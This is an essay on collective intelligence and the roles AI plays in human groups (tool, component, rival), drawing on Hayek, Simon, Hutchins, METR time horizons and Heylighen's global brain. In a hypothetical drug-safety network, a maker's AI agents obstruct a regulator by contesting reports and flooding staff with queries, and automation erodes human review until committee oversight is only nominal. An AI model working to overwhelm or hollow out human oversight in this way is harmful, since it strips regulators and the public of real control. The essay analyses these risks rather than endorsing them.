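# Collective intelligence and the role of AI: tool, component or rival in human-machine information processing

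## What collective intelligence is, and three roles AI can play in it

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured by the group's results rather than its members' individual ability. Economists have studied it in markets, psychologists in small laboratory teams, and anthropologists in places such as a ship's bridge. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the "wisdom of crowds", where people judge independently and someone averages their answers, from collective intelligence in a narrower sense, where members respond to one another and adjust. They add that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

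AI systems now take part in groups of both kinds, and people disagree about how to describe their role. Some see AI as a tool that people use, some as a working part of a larger thinking system, and some as a competitor that takes influence away from people. The choice among these views affects how much control people keep over what the group does. It also depends on how groups think.

### How a group can know what no member knows

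The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that his colleagues had been solving the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be an exercise in logic if one mind knew every fact about resources, techniques and preferences. But these facts are scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory bits. Many are mundane, such as that a machine is idle, a steamer is about to sail half empty, or a merchant has surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it could not obtain knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place", because it would have to receive it as statistics. Statisticians group together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

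So the person on the spot has to decide, but that person knows almost nothing about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices help fill this gap. Suppose a source of tin closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, so users economise and some switch to substitutes. The users of those substitutes look for substitutes in turn, and the adjustment spreads although perhaps only a handful of people know which event started it, and nobody else needs to know. Prices and official statistics are both coarse-grainings, summaries that drop most of the detail, but statistics go to a planner who lacks the local facts, whereas prices reach people who have them. Hayek did not think the result perfect, and he granted that the mechanism works less well when prices are rigid.

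Much economic coordination happens outside markets. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, put the share of American economic activity that takes place inside firms and other organisations at roughly eighty percent in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), and firms make almost no use of markets internally. He thought organisations take the form they do because minds are limited. In a passage that appears in Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), he named three limits on a decision-maker: unconscious skills and habits, values and ideas of purpose, and knowledge relevant to the job. People with such limits cannot find the best option, so they "satisfice", or accept one that is good enough. For example, a manager choosing a supplier sets minimum standards for price, quality and delivery and takes a firm that meets them all. If none does,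 the manager keeps searching and gradually lowers the standards until a firm passes.

An organisation lets people with limited minds handle problems too large for any one of them. Its members divide the work into specialised jobs and combine the results through lines of authority and communication. Economists disagreed about whether these limits and arrangements affect the outcome. Milton Friedman and others held that one may assume perfect optimisers so long as the predictions about whole markets are correct. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, replied that nobody had directly observed firms balancing marginal cost against marginal revenue, as the theory of perfect rationality requires, and that limited rationality explains the observed regularities at least as well. If he was right, predicting what an organisation will decide requires knowing its goals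 and circumstances, and also who handles which information and in what order.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went to sea to study the navigation team of a US Navy ship, and *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the team as a single cognitive system. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how the team fixes the ship's position near a harbour. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, take compass bearings on a total of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings down and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws them as lines on a chart, and the ship lies inside the triangle the lines form. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water, and two supervisors interpret the chart and instruct the helmsman. Up to ten people do this about every three minutes, and none of them is aware of everything that is going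 on. This is an example of collective cognition, in which remembering, judging and deciding are spread over several people, machines or records.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a navigation team on a large ship that lost an important piece of equipment while entering harbour and had to find another way to do the calculations. After a chaotic search, the team settled into a stable new division of labour, much like one a designer would have drawn up, though parts of it were unplanned. Each sailor had adapted to what the nearest colleague seemed to need. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of the participants had. This is one observer's reading of one incident, so it can show that such things happen but not how often.

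Hutchins concluded that groups have cognitive properties that cannot be predicted from those of their members. Simon similarly defined a complex system as one whose overall behavior is hard to infer even for someone who knows its parts and the laws of their interaction, and Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, applies this definition to Hayek's markets. The idea of a global brain takes this thinking to its limit by treating people, computers and the links between them as one planet-wide system. But Hutchins warned that groups are not always cleverer than individuals, and his computer simulations of communicating groups produced the surprising result that more communication does not always help.

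### Measuring a group's ability

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tried to measure the abilities of groups with the method psychologists use on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, usually yields one general factor, called *g*, that accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation. Woolley and colleagues gave tests to whole groups and looked for an equivalent, which they called *c*.

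In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgments and negotiation over scarce resources, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor explained 43 percent of the variation in scores, and the next explained 18 percent. A group's *c* score correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people and a harder design task at the end, the first factor explained 44 percent of the variation. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more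 women also scored higher, largely because the women in the sample did better on the eyes test.

Other researchers have had trouble finding *c*. Credé and Howardson re-analysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor, and Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Barlow and Dennis did not find the factor in groups that worked online (*'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). Bates and Gupta attributed about 80 percent of the differences between groups to the members' average IQ, which would mean that *c* is mostly *g*.

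Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected 19 samples and found that Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the general factor, *c*, in every attempt, while independent teams had failed in part or entirely in all seven of their samples. Allegiance to the theory may explain the difference, but so may the number of tasks. The independent teams tested between 26 and 86 groups per sample on three to five tasks, whereas Woolley and affiliated researchers mostly used six or more, and a general factor is harder to identify with fewer tasks. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and reported strong support for *c*, which was better predicted by how a group collaborates than by its members' skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, objected that all 22 studies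 were the team's own. Their own experiment favoured two factors over one, but with 85 students in 29 groups it was probably too small to settle the matter.

*c* looks like a useful predictor, but a less remarkable one than it first seemed. Rowe, Hattie and Hester estimated its correlation with performance on later group tasks at 0.26. The correlation between members' average IQ and group performance was 0.28 when averaged over three earlier meta-analyses, and 0.06, with wide uncertainty, in Rowe, Hattie and Hester's own five samples. These figures make it hard to say that either measure predicts better than the other. The definition of collective intelligence does not depend on *c*. Even if a group is good at checkers and poor at design, one can still ask whether a change in its membership, such as adding an AI system, improves its results on a given task.

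### Three roles and three tests

Thomas Malone, a management scholar at MIT and one of Woolley's co-authors, ranks the roles AI can play in a group by how much authority it has, from tool through assistant and peer to manager. Cui and Yasseri list assistant, teammate, coach, manager and embodied partner (a robot), and they describe the whole group as a network with layers for thinking, information exchange and physical contact. Both schemes suit a group whose members want roughly the same thing. Unlike either scheme, a division into tool, component and rival has a place for an AI system that someone has set to work against the group, and for people who find they can no longer manage without AI.

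As a tool, AI produces something that a person evaluates before anyone acts on it. As a component, it feeds its output directly into the work of other members of a collective, which comes to depend on it. As a rival, it pursues aims that conflict with people's, or takes over positions from which people used to influence outcomes.

| Test | Tool | Component | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The person who uses it | The collective, through shared goals and rules | An opponent or the system itself; in a case of displacement, perhaps the collective |
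| Does a person decide between the output and its effect? | Yes, each time | Usually not | Not the people who bear the effect, or only in form |
| Can the collective work if the AI goes? | Yes, more slowly | Only after it reorganises | Yes, if the AI was an opponent; hardly, if it has displaced people |

In a simplified drug-safety network, for example, hospitals report suspected side effects to a regulator. Its analysts group the reports and look for complaints that follow the same drug more often than chance would explain, and a committee decides whether to issue a warning. The drug's makers follow the reports too. A nurse who sees one patient with liver failure cannot tell whether the drug caused it, but the committee would never hear of the case without the nurse. It takes dozens of reports together to show that the drug harms the liver. This knowledge is fragile in the ways Hayek and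 Simon would lead us to expect. The nurse may have noticed something the form has no box for, and the analysts, who cannot investigate every cluster, settle on a threshold that seems good enough.

An analyst with four hundred reports to read might ask a large model for a summary. Large models, such as those behind chatbots, are statistical models trained on very large amounts of human-made text, images or other data. The analyst reads the summary, opens some of the originals and decides whether to take the matter to the committee. The model is a tool here, because without it the work would take longer but otherwise go on as before.

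Suppose next that the hospitals, the makers and the regulator all install AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks through software with little or no human input between steps. The hospitals' agents draft reports from patient records, the regulator's agents merge duplicates and request missing dose information, and the makers' agents attach trial data. Nobody reads all of these exchanges, and the committee receives a ranked list. The agents are now components of the system. Everyone involved still wants to find dangerous drugs, but when an agent wrongly merges two patients into one, a case drops out of the count without any person deciding that it should.

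Whether the network could survive without them is a matter of degree, as it was on Hutchins's ship, where the team lost its equipment but still reached harbour. Hutchins credited the spread of knowledge among the sailors with making the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure" (AcaWiki, *The technology of team navigation*). The regulator would similarly need enough analysts who still know how to sort reports by hand.

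The rival role can arise in two ways. In one, a maker sets its agents to prevent a warning. They contest each report, suggest other causes for each patient's illness and send the regulator more queries than its staff can answer. The agents are pursuing the aim their owner gave them, without any malfunction. The other involves no hostility. The regulator is pleased with the automatic sorting and stops replacing analysts who retire, and after some years no one on the staff can tell from the raw reports when the ranked list is wrong. The committee still votes, but its members can no longer reach any view other than the one the list suggests.

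A role is a relation between a system and a group of people, so one system can have several roles at once. If the maker's staff check every submission before it goes out, the maker's agents are a tool for the staff and a rival to the regulator. The summariser that the analyst uses as a tool is already close to a component for the committee, because the committee sees only what comes through. If the analyst stops opening the originals, the same software, unchanged, begins to displace the analyst. The line between a component and this kind of rival is blurred, and it may be visible only in hindsight.

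### What oversight means in each role

Human oversight is people's ability to observe what a system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and change or stop it. When AI is a tool, oversight seems to be in place because a person makes the decision, but that person may not really be judging the AI's output. A summary that omits the three reports that mattered reads as smoothly as one that includes them, and an analyst who checks only the summary will not notice the gap. Oversight therefore depends partly on how often the analyst goes back to the originals and whether the workload leaves time for it.

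When AI agents serve as components, an overseer has no single output to approve. Someone has to see how the agents' work combines and be able to stop one agent without bringing down the rest. Ship navigation is a partial precedent. No one on the bridge saw everything, but Keller and Bazerman relate that sailors in training gained a wider understanding of the whole process, which the more senior ones could use to monitor the juniors. Committee members who have never sorted a report lack that understanding. They also run into Simon's limits, because no one can read the messages of thousands of agents, so they must rely on samples and summaries that other AI systems may well have produced.

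When AI is a rival, people may or may not still have the power to refuse it. The regulator cannot switch off agents that belong to a maker, so it needs legal authority over the company and staff with enough time to see through the objections. If AI has displaced the regulator's own analysts, the regulator can still shut down its sorting system at any time, but it would then have no warnings to issue.

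## AI as a tool: large models as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to look for a mind in a model. This claim is more ambitious than calling AI a tool because someone has to switch it on. It is probably the best-developed defence of the tool view, although markets are an odd sort of tool, since prices take effect without anyone inspecting them first.

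### Summaries of what people have written

Farrell and colleagues start from Hayek's account of prices and point out that other institutions work in a similar way. An election turns millions of opinions into a result, and a statistical office turns a year of production into one figure for gross domestic product. These summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can reconstruct the original from them. The loss is part of what makes them useful, because nobody could act on the full detail, but it can also do harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities that led to the financial crisis were building.

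The next step is to show that a large model is a summary of the same kind, made from what people have written. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives the technical version. A language model is a probability model of sequences of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it:

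P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to make the texts in its training collection as probable as possible. Given a prompt, the model then samples a continuation from its estimate of what tends to follow. Most prompts have no exact match in the collection, so the model has to treat different-looking contexts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing is why a model can give a sensible answer to a new question. It also determines which distinctions the model ignores, and Shalizi counts this among the reasons the models are lossy.

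People can look things up in this summary or have a model rework it, such as by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor or condensing ornate prose. Farrell and colleagues compare this reworking to what markets and states do with the information they collect. The material still comes from other people, so on this account someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during its training.

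On this view, treating large models as minds is a category error, though the argument may reach that conclusion too quickly. People tell stories through invented characters and talk about markets and states as though these had intentions, so they naturally do the same with a program that converses. Farrell and colleagues regard chatbots as successors to invented characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In their view, the models lack the ability of people and other animals to perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. Shalizi adds that fearing such models will become uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He argues that a prompt telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

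The premises show where a model's knowledge comes from, but they don't establish what a system built around the model can do. People also get most of their knowledge from others. Farrell and colleagues grant that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the missing abilities, so the charge of a category error is a claim about the systems of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

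Shalizi mentions a second opening in a footnote, which is that developers can deliberately train a model away from the distribution of its source texts. They already do this to some extent when they use human ratings, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model for getting the right result, goes further. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. By learning from which programs run and which crash, a model learns something beyond what programmers wrote down.

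### Who gains from a summary

Farrell and Shalizi took the argument further in a 2026 essay on coarse-graining for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their first example is macaques, which exchange signals of submission that roughly record which animal would beat which in a fight, so each can decide whether to fight or give way without remembering every past encounter. People in a village can manage with gossip, but societies of millions need impersonal summaries such as grades, censuses and prices. Farrell and Shalizi add large models to this list and call all of these social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people.

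Their main addition to the 2025 article is a discussion of power. A summary that drops details will usually suit some people better than others. Their example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago, where nineteenth-century grain merchants sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix a little good grain into poor grain until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how a system that seemed so technical worked against them.

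Large models make this kind of complaint even harder. They create a relation between the user and the people who wrote the training texts, but the user sees only a machine. Researchers with access to the model and its training data can trace an output to particular source texts, but ordinary users and authors have no such access. Even the developers often cannot tell which distinctions a model uses internally, since some may match no human concept. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to know that something they dislike is happening to them but to struggle to say what it is.

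They also stress a trade-off common to all statistical models. A model trained to do well on average does better in common situations at the expense of rare ones, and its output may not show that a situation is rare. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could also make culture more uniform. The trade-off matters a great deal in the drug-safety network described in the previous section, because a model summarising the reports is most likely to drop the details that fit no familiar pattern. Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, found the same problem in software that analyses public comments on government policy. It groups common opinions well but tends to miss the unusual comments that would have taught officials something.

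Most of the essay concerns bureaucracy. Some enthusiasts see bureaucracy as a chain of command in which orders lose a little accuracy at each level, and they expect AI agents to carry out the leader's wishes exactly. Such ideas partly influenced Elon Musk's DOGE project, which made deep cuts to the American federal administration. Someone close to the project told one of the essay's authors that firing large numbers of experts would not harm national security, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the jobs anyway.

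Farrell and Shalizi respond by citing Simon, who saw that officials at every level choose between goals that have no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that employed people during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. An algorithm can find the best policy only after someone has decided how to weigh the goals against each other, and that decision is political. A language model will produce an answer if asked to balance them, but there is no general way to measure whether the answer is good.

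Models can still do plenty of useful work in government. The branches of the American armed forces differ so much in vocabulary that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise terms, and models translate between such jargons very well. However, some differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation may hide these until an operation begins. Models can also connect a file in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida, which eases Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge and gives the state information it could not previously get. Senior officials in China, who have long struggled with subordinates who falsify figures, may turn to model-written reports, and the subordinates may then tailor their documents to the model. One "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with such models will be harder to control than either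 critics or enthusiasts expect.

Much of this seems to fit common experience of large offices, but Farrell and Shalizi say they are not testing their view against its rivals, and they do not measure how officials and models perform on the same cases. Human officials also overlook unusual cases, and Farrell and Shalizi note that bureaucracies are notoriously bad at taking in feedback. Without a comparison of officials and models, it is unclear whether a model enlarges these blind spots or only moves them.

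### Normal technology and its policies

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) address policy in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as a separate species, which they say both optimists and pessimists do. They use the title phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. One can accept the description without the prediction, and much of the dispute about the essay is over whether the first supports the second.

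The prediction rests on how technologies spread. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. The large language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation built on it. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps and continues as they adapt what they do to the technology. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this sequence. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell cites another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, that air traffic control still depends partly on technology from the middle of the last century because changing the organisation around it is so hard. Narayanan and Kapoor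 apply the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, they wrote that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design, so redesigning the systems will not remove them.

On this view, people and organisations keep control of AI partly because firms want that control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capabilities from the power its owners give it, and they expect that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. More and more human work would then consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking their work. Separate empirical research examines how well people do this checking.

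They oppose nonproliferation, in which a government tries to prevent misuse by limiting who has powerful models, because it would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone exposed when a single safeguard failed. They prefer resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb harm whatever its source. For example, they would rely on better mail filters and the protections in browsers and operating systems to defend against fraudulent emails written by AI, since a request for an ordinary business email does not reveal the sender's intent. This argument is strong for harms that resemble existing ones, but weaker for harms that could do irreparable damage before anyone has built the defences.

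The argument also doesn't count against regulation in general. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss new work, notes that it doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the central inference. On its reading, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, and therefore normal, but the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption shows that people have time to react, but not what effects they will face.

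Farrell's complaint in Programmable Mutter is friendlier. He says Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will have large and unpredictable social effects but, as computer scientists, have few specific ideas about what these will be. He thinks adoption is slow because it requires deep social changes, and because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. In his reading of history, "normal" technologies have been upending societies for two centuries.

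Both pairs of authors mean much the same thing by control, namely governing the people who own and use AI. Farrell and colleagues list the institutions that tempered earlier technologies. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and finance acquired deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets. People inside and outside each industry worked to establish these institutions, sometimes for a long time, and then had to keep revising them.

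For the drug regulator, this means the agency answers for its warnings whatever software it uses, and the supplier can be liable if it sold a summariser that loses reports of rare illnesses. Professional norms would oblige analysts to read a share of the originals. Competition also matters because a few companies own the largest models. Farrell and colleagues fear that these companies will keep most of the gains while the writers whose work the models summarise get little. If small, cheap models come to do much of the work of large ones, Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralised economy. Liability remains difficult because someone who sues has to be able to say what went wrong, which the Chicago farmers could hardly do with wheat.

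### Whether a tool can stay a tool

The argument about whether AI could remain a tool is older than large language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute, which wanted to prevent disaster from superhuman AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both might calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent would then carry it out, while a tool would show it to the user along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person but leaves the driver free to ignore them. He thought much of the danger would vanish if advanced AI worked the same way.

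The example makes the proposal look a little better than it is, because a driver can judge a route at a glance. A chemist given the design of a new molecule may have no quick way to tell whether it is safe, and in that case choosing to follow the advice comes close to letting the machine act.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave a different reply, based on economics, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so firms whose AI can act on its own will outcompete firms whose AI only advises, most obviously in fields such as high-speed trading. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time, and can learn from the results. On this argument, competition will push AI makers towards agents even if tools would be safer.

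K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, looked for a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI development produces systems for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and that each delivers a bounded result with bounded resources. If developing new systems becomes one of these services, the collection can acquire any ability that people ask for. AI could then improve AI very quickly through many separate services under human direction, with no single agent rewriting itself. Unlike Gwern, Drexler thought that one general agent would offer its owner little that the services did not.

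By late 2026, Gwern seems to have been right about demand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI in October at $2,400 at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These researchers work for a firm that makes such agents, so they are well placed to judge the agents' value, but companies in other industries, such as insurance, would probably give up less.

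Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that an AI laboratory has fewer obstacles to adoption than any other workplace. Much of Drexler's argument also still holds, since people give these agents specific, bounded jobs and no single general agent has replaced the collection of services. But the jobs have grown, and a service that works for days on one instruction is hard to distinguish from the agent that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

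### Agents that finish long tasks alone

The standard measure of that size comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and an agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

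In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the systems then available were very far from matching people's ability to act on a changing world and revise beliefs as evidence accumulates. An agent that spends hours debugging a complex program, where each repair exposes a new fault, does at least a narrow version of this.

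Critics have attacked the measure itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. He cites METR's own list of ways its original tasks were easier than real work, including that software can score all of them, few have penalties for mistakes, and none involve cooperating or competing with other agents. METR also warns that its human completion times come from people new to the project, and that an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

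Data from inside the laboratories support the critics' view of the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. At a success rate of about half, the threshold METR uses, the time horizon on OpenAI's everyday work is therefore a few hours, compared with a day or more on METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter threshold of 80 percent and estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes for Google. He also says the gap is growing.

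The weakness is greatest where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These corrections lower the figures but do not reverse the trend. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 percent in March and doubled in seven months. For the view of AI as a tool, what the person does while an agent works matters more than whether the agent can work alone for three hours or thirty. An agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests for three hours has taken hundreds of actions before its user looks at the result, and some may have had effects outside the user's computer. The user can still test a finished program, so the agent partly remains a tool. Agents do best on the tasks that are easiest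 to test, but if software can run the tests, nobody needs to watch them.

Shalizi maintained in 2025 that language models lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. That is plausible for a model that only continues a text, but much less so for one inside a program that runs the model's code, compares the result with a target and tries again until they match, since a thermostat also works by comparing and correcting. The goal belongs to the whole system of model, software and target, which is also what people buy.

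The best reply on behalf of Farrell and Shalizi drops the comparison of large models to card catalogues and keeps the comparison to markets. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast systems of information processing and control that constantly draw more of the world into themselves. Shalizi wrote that they have a "drive" to expand, choosing the word because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. A market can close a factory and a ministry can evict a family, though neither the market nor the ministry as a whole has a mind. Long chains of effective action therefore do not prove that a system has a mind, and societies have centuries of practice in governing systems that act without one.

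This answers the objection as far as minds are concerned, but it concedes that AI systems may act on the world for long periods and against the interests of the people in their way. The tool role then no longer describes them, as the comparison with markets shows. Nobody approves each price before it closes a factory, and an economy cannot stop using prices and carry on more slowly. In both respects, a market is closer to a component that everyone depends on than to a tool.

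The comparison also has a limit that matters for control, because markets and bureaucracies run on people. A clerk can lose a file on purpose or warn a family before an eviction, and a trader can refuse a deal, so insiders' conscience and self-interest have always helped the law control them. If a company hands the clerk's work to AI agents, a court can still fine its owners, and Farrell's remedies still apply to them, but the court will have fewer witnesses.

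## AI as part of a global brain

Once an AI system resembles a market more than an instrument, its effects depend on the larger system that includes it and its users. The boldest description of that system is the global brain, which spans the whole planet. In this view, AI and its users are both components.

### From Wells's encyclopaedia to a web that learns

In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia that anyone could consult. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and copies in several countries would protect it against disaster. Wells expected that people who shared the same facts would come to share a purpose, which would help bring world peace. The encyclopaedia would only store knowledge, and its readers would make the decisions.

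In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen traces two other lines of thought that led to the idea. Some writers compared society to a living body, with roads as its arteries. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this comparison at length, but he thought it failed for the mind, because thought and feeling are concentrated in one part of an animal but spread across all members of a society. Others expected a higher consciousness to emerge from ever denser communication. They included the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain". Heylighen suspects them of wishful thinking. One of their arguments was that humanity would become brain-like as its population approached ten billion, supposedly the number of neurons in a brain. The usual estimate is now nearer a hundred billion,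 and matching the number would not explain how the parts come to cooperate.

Neurons that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected, and in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) Heylighen applied the same rule to the web. The more people read page B soon after page A, the stronger the link between the pages should become, while unused links fade. A program could then answer a question by starting from the most relevant pages and following the strongest links. Given the words "building", "work" and "paper", a prototype returned "office". Prices would guide the choice among goods, and rankings would guide most other choices. Google's PageRank, for example, treats a page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it. Software would then act on the choice, such as by ordering the chosen product. Heylighen thought this needed no sophisticated AI, because the intelligence would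 come from organising what users already did.

He expected most of these developments within 10 to 20 years, so by 2027 at the latest. Recommendation software now learns from what its users click, and AI agents can order goods. The fully automatic distribution network that he also predicted does not yet exist.

### Why a network and not a machine

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden*, expects superhuman intelligence to be spread over all the people and devices that the internet connects, whereas many writers on superhuman AI imagine a single machine that improves itself until it outthinks everyone. He argues that a mind gets better at solving problems by acting on the world, noticing what happens and correcting itself, which requires a rich exchange with its surroundings. A computer cut off from the world can rearrange the information it already holds, but it cannot find out whether a new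 drug works. Billions of people can observe and act on the world, and the internet already connects them to sensors, databases and machines. On this argument, if anything more intelligent than a person arises, it will come from that network, with computers as parts of it.

This is a good argument against fearing a machine cut off from the world, but it is weaker against coding agents, which already interact with the world in their own narrow way. A system can also need the world without needing people. Heylighen says sensing, deciding and acting are among the functions that will move onto the network. Each move gives the network a way to interact with the world without going through a person, so it could go on meeting his requirement while depending less and less on people.

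One could reply that AI systems have no aims of their own, and Heylighen was still writing about AI's lack of goal-directedness in March 2026 in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. But a network can also leave people behind while serving the aims of whoever owns it.

### Why Heylighen expects it to be benign

Heylighen argues that a centrally controlled global system would work badly, although people who hear society compared to an organism tend to think of Stalin or the Borg, the hive-minded cyborgs of *Star Trek*. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the system it controls. No centre can match the variety of a whole society, so an efficient system has to delegate. A hospital's managers need to know whether the rooms are clean but not how the cleaners clean them, so they can hand the job to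 an outside firm. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants stray from the trail. The Soviet economy failed partly because planners sent out orders but received too little information about their effects, a diagnosis close to Hayek's. Heylighen concludes that a well-functioning global system would give its members more freedom, and that growing mutual dependence would make it harder for any one organisation to dominate the rest.

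He thinks rules and governments are still necessary. Drivers give up the freedom to choose their side of the road and gain a much greater freedom to travel. Markets cannot correct their own bubbles or pollution, so a government has to constrain everyone who trades. Voters can replace a government that does this badly.

By 2013 Heylighen had expanded his forecast and expected the global brain to acquire practical versions of four divine attributes within a few decades. It would know whatever was needed to solve people's problems, be available everywhere, supply any product at negligible cost and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He warned that the transition could bring failures that cascade through tightly connected systems, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a backlash against rapid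 change. He still called the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offered it as a counterweight to pessimism about such things as superintelligent robots.

The argument from delegation seems right, but it limits control over how work is done, not the power to set standards. A hospital manager who knows nothing about mops still decides what counts as clean, and a company that ranks web pages sets a standard for millions of authors without managing any of them. The 2007 paper itself predicts that global competition will leave fewer suppliers of each product and perhaps create worldwide monopolies, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that no organisation will dominate.

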